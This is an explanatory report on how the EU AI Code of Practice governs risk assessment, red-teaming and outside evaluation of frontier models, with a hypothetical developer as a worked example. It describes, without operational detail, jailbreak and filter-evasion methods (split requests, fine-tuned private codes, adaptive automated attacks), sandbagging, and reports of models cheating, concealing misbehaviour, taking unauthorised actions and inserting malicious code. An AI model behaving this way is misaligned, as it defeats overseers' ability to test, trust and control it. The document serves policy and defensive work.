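Halfway through training, Norland runs its 200 questions automatically and the model scores 31 percent, up from 22 percent for its predecessor. The result is well below the tier, but the model is improving fast enough that Norland starts building the filter months before release. If a light test raises concern, the Code requires the signatory to test more widely or deeply, or to start the full process early.

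### Identifying the risks and how they could happen

Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks for every model that the chapter covers.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** risks come from enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. A model need not invent a new weapon to pose this risk, because significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people is enough.
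- **Loss of control** means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It can happen without a malicious user, for example if a model deceives its developers or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with weapons, making attacks much easier counts as well as making them more damaging.
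- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that talks one customer into an overpriced insurance policy would fall outside it.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the broad types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It must consider examples such as major accidents, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. A risk identified this way counts as systemic only if it meets the rest of the definition.

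To help with this analysis, Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, 10 behavioural tendencies and 13 other circumstances that can be sources of risk. The circumstances include "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", so a signatory has to consider weak safeguards when it identifies risks, before it has measured how weak they are.

For each risk, the signatory then writes scenarios of how it might occur. The Code requires only that the number and level of detail of these scenarios be "appropriate". Because the testers must later match the abilities of the attackers in the scenarios, a company that describes only unskilled attackers can justify an easier test.

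Norland writes two biological scenarios. In one, a biology graduate works alone with an ordinary paid account. In the other, a well-funded group includes a virologist and a programmer. Testers could reasonably stop at clever prompts for the first scenario, but the second requires them to try custom software and fine-tuning as well.

### Finding out what the model can do

Before testing, the signatory gathers information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as scientific literature, past incidents and studies of rival models. This helps testers choose useful tasks. If any good textbook answers a question, a model's success on it is weak evidence of added risk.

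The model evaluations must then establish the most dangerous things the model can do. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It lists techniques such as allowing the model more computation per answer, supplying tools, rewriting prompts and fine-tuning. The testers must match the abilities of relevant misusers and the expected conditions of use. If customers will connect the model to a web browser and a code interpreter, for example, the testers need equivalent tools.

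Norland's testers use a version of the model without refusals and with no filter, and add one technique at a time.

| Version of the model (hypothetical results) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Planned release version, simple prompts | 6% |
| Version without refusals or filter, simple prompts | 38% |
| The same, with a search tool and five attempts per question | 55% |
| The same, also fine-tuned on biology papers | 63% |

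Testing only the planned release version would have put the model at a tenth of the tier's threshold, when the model is actually above that threshold. Some of the difference comes from allowing five attempts. But repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can recognise the right answer, and the virologist in Norland's second scenario probably could, while the lone graduate might not.

Developers already use some of these methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the requirements of Appendix 3.2 with what developers report. It records biological test results based on five attempts and cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model can produce. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.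 The framework also treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since tools and techniques keep improving after the test.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires testers to minimise this risk, again with state-of-the-art techniques. Norland compares the model's answers on dangerous questions with its answers on equally hard but harmless ones, and checks its written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers may also bring out knowledge it was withholding. None of these checks is conclusive. A model could sandbag on both sets of questions, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer.

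### Testing whether the safeguards hold

Adversarial testing must also show whether the safeguards stop an attacker from using the model's capabilities. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The safeguards can include training, filters and staged access, in which vetted users get the model first.

These tests must be more thorough the more the release decision relies on the safeguards. If Norland's unprotected model had scored 20 percent, the company could have argued that the model lacked the knowledge to be dangerous, and a modest test of the filter might have been enough. But the model scored 63 percent, so the filter is the main reason to think the release is safe, and Norland has to test the filter as hard as it can.

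Appendix 3.3 requires the tests to take account of whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people have circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Norland first sends the filter 500 dangerous requests in plain language, and the filter blocks 495. Norland also sends ordinary biology questions, because a filter that blocked most of them would be useless to doctors and researchers. One of the Code's recitals encourages methods that limit biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

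The red team then makes 500 attempts to get dangerous help past the filter, and 140 of them (28 percent) succeed. Most of the successful attempts split a request over several prompts that look harmless on their own, and the filter misses them because it checks each prompt separately. Testing with plain requests had not revealed this weakness.

Fine-tuning attacks need a separate test. The filter is not part of the model, so customers cannot remove it by fine-tuning. But they might train the model to understand a private code that the filter would not recognise, and then send requests in that code. Norland's testers manage this within a few days.

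The Code also requires the signatory to consider how it will distribute the model. If Norland planned to publish the weights, a filter that is adequate for an online service could be worthless, because anyone could run the model without it. The company would have to rely on safeguards inside the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, and test whether attackers could undo them by fine-tuning.

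The Code does not specify the maximum share of attacks that can succeed against a "sufficiently robust" safeguard. It is also statistically difficult to determine how much a low share can prove.

### How rigorous the tests must be

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in three respects. *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Norland has to use enough questions, repeat the runs under varied conditions, and make sure that the questions were not in the training data. *External validity* means that the results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, so Norland has to document how its questions differ from real laboratory work. *Reproducibility* means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

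External validity is probably the hardest of these to achieve, because users can phrase a request in countless ways. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models on them. They reworded each item in four ways and placed it in a simulated work scenario. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted a model's worst result on each item instead of its average.

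Part of that fall is arithmetic, since the lowest of several results is usually below their average. Some of the rewritten items also no longer tested the original harm; a human checker found that 83 percent of a sample preserved it. The worst case is still more relevant to deliberate misuse than the average, because an attacker will keep the wording that works. A signatory that reported only averages would make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

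The Code's general standard for evaluations is "at least state-of-the-art", and its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best, so signatories have to do better than those. In April 2026, nine months after the Code was published, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) was still addressing how to establish what the standard requires. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the paper, had been a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

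The open standard leaves many decisions to the company. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify to the AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks for it. But her concern about comparing results is sound. GovAI found the same problem in biological testing, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Even if Norland and a competitor both report 63 percent, the figures may measure different abilities.

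### Estimating the risk and deciding on release

Test results are only part of a risk estimate. The signatory must also build on its scenarios to model how the harm would come about, and then estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". Norland uses a table of labels and rates the biological risk of the unprotected model as "possible" in probability and "catastrophic" in severity. A good filter would make the attack less likely but no less deadly, so only the probability label can change.

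Labels are hard to check. The Code does not define "unlikely" or "very unlikely", so two companies could look at the same evidence and choose different labels.

The signatory then compares its findings with its tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated the risk, and attackers may get round the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be. Norland sets a margin of ten points on its biological test, so it treats the tier as reached at 50 percent. The result of 55 percent, before fine-tuning, would already have been enough to require safeguards. Norland also assumes that real attackers will have more time than its red team, so it wants the filter to withstand testers who know how the filter works.

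A signatory may proceed only if it finds each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take measures to reduce the risk, such as postponing or restricting the release, or withdrawing a model that is already available. It must then add safeguards as needed and repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. The same applies if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

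Because 28 percent of attacks succeed, Norland cannot call the biological risk acceptable. It postpones the release and adds two filters, one that scans whole conversations and one that checks the model's answers. It also suspends accounts that repeatedly trigger either filter and does not let customers fine-tune this model.

Norland has also promised some vaccine researchers a version without the filters, which needs its own scenario. A researcher might misuse it, or someone might steal a researcher's login. The Code's definition of a model covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards, so Norland must assess this version as well as the public one. GovAI found that biological evaluations address such trusted-access programmes less consistently than standard releases. Norland limits the unfiltered version to a few named institutes and monitors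 how they use it.

In the second round, the red team knows how the filters work and makes 500 new attempts. Three succeed, but none yields a complete answer. Norland now rates an attack as "very unlikely", finds the risk acceptable and decides to release. The AI Office might disagree, but the Code sets no maximum number of successful attempts. The Office would have to argue that the testers could have used better attacks, or that Norland gave weak reasons for basing its "very unlikely" rating on the test result.

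### Models similar to one already assessed

The Code has lighter rules for a "similarly safe or safer" model, because much of this work would be wasteful for a model no more dangerous than one the signatory has already examined. The signatory compares the model with a "safe reference model" separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons.

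Three conditions apply. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could materially increase the risk.

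A few months later, Norland wants to sell a smaller and cheaper version of its model. The original can serve as the reference because it went through the full process and the AI Office has its report. If the small version scores lower on the biological benchmarks and has the same filters, Norland does not have to hire outside testers for biological risk. Norland still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks to show that the exemption applies.

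The exemption is weak because a newer model can qualify as "similarly safe" to one whose safety nobody has established to the Code's standard. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can be a reference model even if it never went through the process, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In practice, the exemption is of limited use to frontier developers, because their new leading models usually score higher than their old ones. A company also can't easily use a competitor's closed model as a reference, because it needs detailed knowledge of that model's design, capabilities and safeguards.

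If a reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that it was less safe than the signatory believed, the signatory has six months to find another. Otherwise it must complete the parts of the process it skipped for the newer model.

### What the Model Report must record

The signatory sets out its case for the release in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The Code does not require the signatory to wait for an answer before the release. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must still supply an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape.

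The full report has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what foreseeable conditions would make the risks unacceptable. It must describe how the signatory identified and modelled the risks, the safeguards it uses and their limitations. It must also give all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the testers ran and scored the evaluations and elicited the model's abilities. Where possible, it also compares the scores with human scores.

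The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk of the fully elicited model. Norland must therefore report the 63 percent alongside the results of the attacks on the filters. The comparison shows the AI Office how much the model's safety depends on the safeguards, which a score for the finished product alone would not show.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is more specific. A report should at minimum state which safeguards were active in each evaluation and whether the testers tried to bypass them. It should also disclose if they tested only a version with reduced safeguards. Otherwise, a reader could take Norland's 6 percent as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, when it mostly reflects refusals.

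For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These help the AI Office judge whether the questions were sensible and the scoring was fair, but they are too few to reveal rare failures. If 2 percent of a model's outputs were dangerous, five random samples would include one only about 10 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory must add any test run that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

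The public sees much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive details. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt. CSET criticises these limits for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of developers' safety practices. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of the attacks on Norland's filters would show people how to defeat them. But that does not justify withholding the company's tiers or its reasons for accepting the risk.

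### Keeping the report up to date

After release, the signatory must keep monitoring the model, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. It must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for the release is no longer valid. Such grounds include a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, and a better test method that casts doubt on earlier results.

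If the signatory itself plans a change that requires an update, it must repeat the full risk process and finish the new report before making the change available. For other updates, the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time". Once the signatory has approved an update, it must give it to the AI Office within five business days.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also supply an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. No update is due if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk identified. The exception for unchanged models applies even though attackers may have improved a great deal in six months. If a signatory learns of better attacks,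 any update would fall under the general duty to update instead.

Norland's report said its case would fail if someone found a reliable way around the filters. Four months after the release, researchers publish a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests. Norland has to reassess the risk and revise the report within a reasonable time, without waiting for the six-month update. If the risk is no longer acceptable, Norland must restrict or withdraw the model until better safeguards pass a new round of testing.

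## When must outsiders test the model, and what access do they get?

Recital 114 of the Act allows a developer's own staff to do the testing. But under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model before release, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The requirement applies to each systemic risk. If outsiders have tested a model only for its ability to help with cyberattacks, the signatory still needs an outside evaluation for biological weapons. The outsiders have to meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the signatory's own testers. The signatory must tell the AI Office whether and how the outsiders' input influenced the release decision, but it can release the model against their advice.

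### The two exceptions

The first exception covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, such as Norland's smaller version.

The other exception applies when a signatory searches early for qualified evaluators but fails to find them. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days, and the signatory must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The signatory must also allow for the added uncertainty. Norland, for example, might widen its safety margin from ten points to fifteen and treat the biological tier as reached at 45 percent instead of 50, but a company could decide that a token adjustment is enough.

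A signatory that uses either exception must justify it in the Model Report. A company that began looking for evaluators only a week before launch would therefore struggle to justify the exception for a lack of evaluators.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

An evaluator needs significant expertise in the relevant risk, and technical skill and experience in testing models. It must also have suitable information security and, if it needs access to commercial secrets, agree to protect them.

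Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from the signatory's control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". The definition does not mention ordinary fees. A consultancy with many other clients could probably be paid for a test and still count as independent, but a small laboratory that earned most of its income from one developer probably could not.

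The Code does not set up a body to accredit evaluators. Each signatory decides who is qualified and explains its choice to the AI Office in the Model Report.

### What evaluators must receive

Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators to "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Access includes, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its chains of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers). It can also include data from inside the model, such as activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next token).

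Internal data can make rare failures easier to find. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to comply with a dangerous request. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing this happen at least once. A tester with the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next word, can estimate the chance of compliance from the probabilities of the model's opening words.

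Evaluators must also get information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results. They need enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineering support to fix bugs that make the model look less capable than it is. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise it could correct the model's answers to the particular questions they asked without fixing the underlying weakness.

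The Code gives "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as an example of adequate testing time for most risks and methods. It does not require this period, although *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a requirement. The period is separate from the 20-day call for evaluators. A signatory could more easily defend a shorter period for an evaluator who reruns an existing automated test than for one who has to design a new test.

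The same paper points out that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" access means in practice, and proposes three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Standard in the Code, on the paper's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with chains of thought or without safeguards | Best practice |
| 2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal data and can fine-tune the model on their own examples | State of the art |
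| 3 | White-box: they have full access to internal data and can change how fine-tuning works | More innovative than the state of the art |

The Code itself does not specify which kinds of access meet these standards. But it requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, so on this reading black-box access would not meet that requirement for most new frontier models.

### Access after release

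Measure 3.5 of the Code, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, gives outsiders access to models already on the market. The signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought from both. It must also publish its criteria for selecting applicants. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this measure too.

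Without such access, a developer's safeguards can hinder research. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because the public version refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a less capable model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Under Measure 3.5, the signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully access confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

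Under that procedure, the signatory can delay publication for at most 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. It can delay longer only if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

These protections appear to cover only evaluators given access by the signatory under the measure, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary paid account may not be protected. The Code also sets no similar limit on delays for evaluators who test a model before its release. The Model Report must include their reports where available, but only as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

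### What outside testers have actually received

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing times from developers' and evaluators' reports. The blogger used AI for the research and spot-checked the results. The table shows several releases since the EU duties began to apply. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

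| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
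| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received its first version of the model four weeks before release. The list is incomplete because developers often do not disclose how long outsiders had. They also do not have to disclose which evaluations they count towards Appendix 3.5, so a short test does not prove a breach. But OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, and the times they disclose are well below the Code's example.

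Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. It received a version of the model twelve days before the launch and expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, welcomed Anthropic's openness about this but objected that outside testers had no time for meaningful tests.

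For outside testers, information about a model can matter as much as time with it. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model and the test conditions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

OpenAI gave METR more access for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) could use the final model and a version without safeguards, read the raw chains of thought and see updated answers to a questionnaire. On the scale proposed by Charnock and colleagues, the access to the model itself was still black-box. METR noticed that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. It warned that if future models appeared to misbehave less, they might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out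 would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

METR examined whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The evaluation was independent in that METR drew its own conclusions, but errors in Anthropic's data could have affected them.

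Anthropic also contracted outside companies to attack the safeguards on Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on this and sent more than 6,500 requests.

### Does the developer have too much control?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers control most of the testing process, including who tests, what they test and what becomes public. Outside testing usually happens because the developer volunteers or pays for it, and payment can create a conflict of interest. Even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), this dependence can implicitly pressure them to avoid findings that would endanger the relationship.

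A developer can have considerable control over what an outside evaluator publishes. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Such an agreement may still satisfy the Code's definition of independence, which covers an evaluator's freedom to reach conclusions but does not mention the freedom to publish them.

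A developer can also drop an evaluator. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, and found that it took unauthorised actions. The report gives no reason for the decision, and there is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute. But nothing in the Code prevents a signatory from replacing an evaluator that has produced unwelcome findings, as long as the new one is qualified.

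Evaluators do not always give in to this pressure. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way, and Apollo refused to give Claude Opus 4.6 a formal assessment. These organisations have reputations to protect, but a less established evaluator might find it harder to displease a client.

Those who defend developers' discretion usually argue that there are few qualified evaluators and that deeper access is dangerous. Both arguments have some merit. The same few organisations appear in most published evaluations. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator could work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns, or misuse a version without safeguards. Someone who tests for several companies might also reveal one developer's secrets to another.

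The tests can also cause problems. In the UK institute's cyber tests, which gave models internet access, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A human rejected the code and investigators found no real harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations.

These risks justify background checks, monitored accounts and interfaces that keep the model's parameters on the developer's servers, but not a three-day test or a right to block conclusions about risk. The shortage of evaluators also makes short notice worse, since a small organisation needs more time to free up staff. A better argument for short tests is that developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts four weeks early may not be testing the final version. Evaluators can reduce that problem by starting early and repeating the most important tests on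 the final version.

Another option is to bring the evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. The evaluators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

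The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators and give them access similar to employees'. The paper recommends that these evaluators keep editorial control of their reports and accept no payment tied to their findings. These terms would address METR's main reservations about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

Official approval of evaluators would limit that choice. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn a state designation by demonstrating their expertise and independence, though it does not oblige developers to use them. The EU's Code obliges signatories to use outside evaluators but lets the signatories decide who is qualified. If the AI Office kept a list of approved evaluators, signatories would find it harder to pick a lenient one or to claim that no qualified evaluator exists.

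## Can current tests show that safeguards are robust enough?

The Code sets no maximum success rate for attacks on a "sufficiently robust" safeguard, so a developer has to argue from its own test results that its safeguards are good enough. Those results support the argument only to the extent that the tested attacks resemble those made after release.

### What a clean result proves

In the second round of tests, Norland's red team made 500 attempts and never got a complete answer to a dangerous request. Suppose that each attempt was an independent random draw from all the attacks people might try, and that a fraction p of those attacks would work. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

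(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 500 attempts, the limit is 0.6 percent. If Norland also counts the three attempts that got partial help as successes, the limit rises to about 1.5 percent. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks work, Norland would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

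Even a limit of 0.6 percent may be too high, because one success may be all an attacker needs. If the true success rate is 0.6 percent, an attacker who makes 500 similar attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. So does a group of fifty people who make ten attempts each and share what works.

Attempts in a real test are rarely independent, either, because red-teamers tend to try variations on a few ideas. If Norland's 500 attempts were variations on ten ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the sample size is effectively ten and the upper limit is about 26 percent.

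### Random attacks and chosen ones

The formula's other assumption, that attackers choose at random, fails badly in practice. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of leading models with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant help with at least 75 percent of 72 harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking.

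Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks (1.8 percent), compared with 231 of the expert's 500 (46 percent). For Grok 4.5, the rates were 6.3 and 77 percent. The random results alone would have understated the expert's success rate against Gemini by a factor of about 25. Random testing was good at locating the weak points, since both methods did best in nearly the same areas, but it gave little idea of how weak they were.

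None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the random ones, the upper limit on the share that work is 0.3 percent, so up to about 300,000 combinations among 100 million could still work. An attack that worked on 60 percent of the requests did not count as a success, although it would probably be enough for someone who needed a single answer. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, because these cost too much to run on such a scale.

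### What adaptive attackers achieve

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack based on what fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others filter inputs or use a check meant to be secret from the attacker.

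The researchers generally kept each defence's original test set-up but replaced the fixed list of attacks with automated methods that adjust after each failed attempt. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests most failed more than 90 percent of the time. For two defences that rely on protective instructions, the attack success rate rose from about 1 percent with fixed attacks to over 95 percent. The most resistant of the four filters still let through 71 percent of attacks.

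An automated search succeeded in 69 percent of the scenarios used to compare it with human participants, who together succeeded in all of them. A developer that uses only automated red-teaming may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not what resources a real attacker would need, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Many of the tests concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack a model working for another person. This differs from a user asking the model for help with a weapon. Most of the defences tested came from academic papers, whereas large developers combine several safeguards.

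The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked safeguards that developers use in practice. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, an automated attack then got past them with 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330. AISI scored the answers to questions about biological misuse by the specific technical details they contained. With some basic prompting strategies added, the average score rose from 0 to 68 percent. A similar attack on the input filter for GPT-5 cost about $210 and reached 76 percent.

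The low prices exclude most of the effort. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The institute also used accounts that the developers had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who triggered the filters so often would probably lose the account, so testing only the filter can make the safeguards as a whole look weaker than they are. Norland's policy of suspending such accounts might stop this attack if the attacker could not easily open new ones. Both developers have since added specific countermeasures.

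The 3,700 hours of testing were good evidence that human attackers would struggle to get past the filters. But no amount of testing of this kind could have shown how the filters would fare against an automated method that nobody had yet invented.

### Newer safeguards take longer to break

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems and found vulnerabilities in every one, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

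Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. Davies also reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, so a good result for one risk is poor evidence about the others. In the institute's data, model capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so safeguards did not improve automatically as models became more capable. Davies attributed the gains to engineering investment, and Timm and colleagues likewise credit the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

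Seven hours of expert work would deter many people, perhaps including the lone graduate in Norland's first scenario, but it is a small obstacle for a funded group. The figure also covers only the time needed to find the first jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness, so the speed of repairs also matters.

### Do public benchmarks cover the right risks?

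Adaptive attacks take time and skill, so developers would find it easier to rely on benchmarks, the standard question sets they already use to compare models. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (*Bench-2-CoP*, 2025) checked how well six benchmarks match the Code's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. The six contain 194,955 questions on subjects ranging from common sense and academic knowledge to social bias.

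Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies that each tests. The researchers then had three language models label the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

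| Capability | Questions that test it, out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |

By contrast, more than 100,000 questions tested whether a model makes false statements. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions under the Code's four specified risks. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88 percent of all questions, but that figure includes every question about false statements or social bias. Only 642 questions tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Each of the other three risks accounted for less than 2 percent of all questions.

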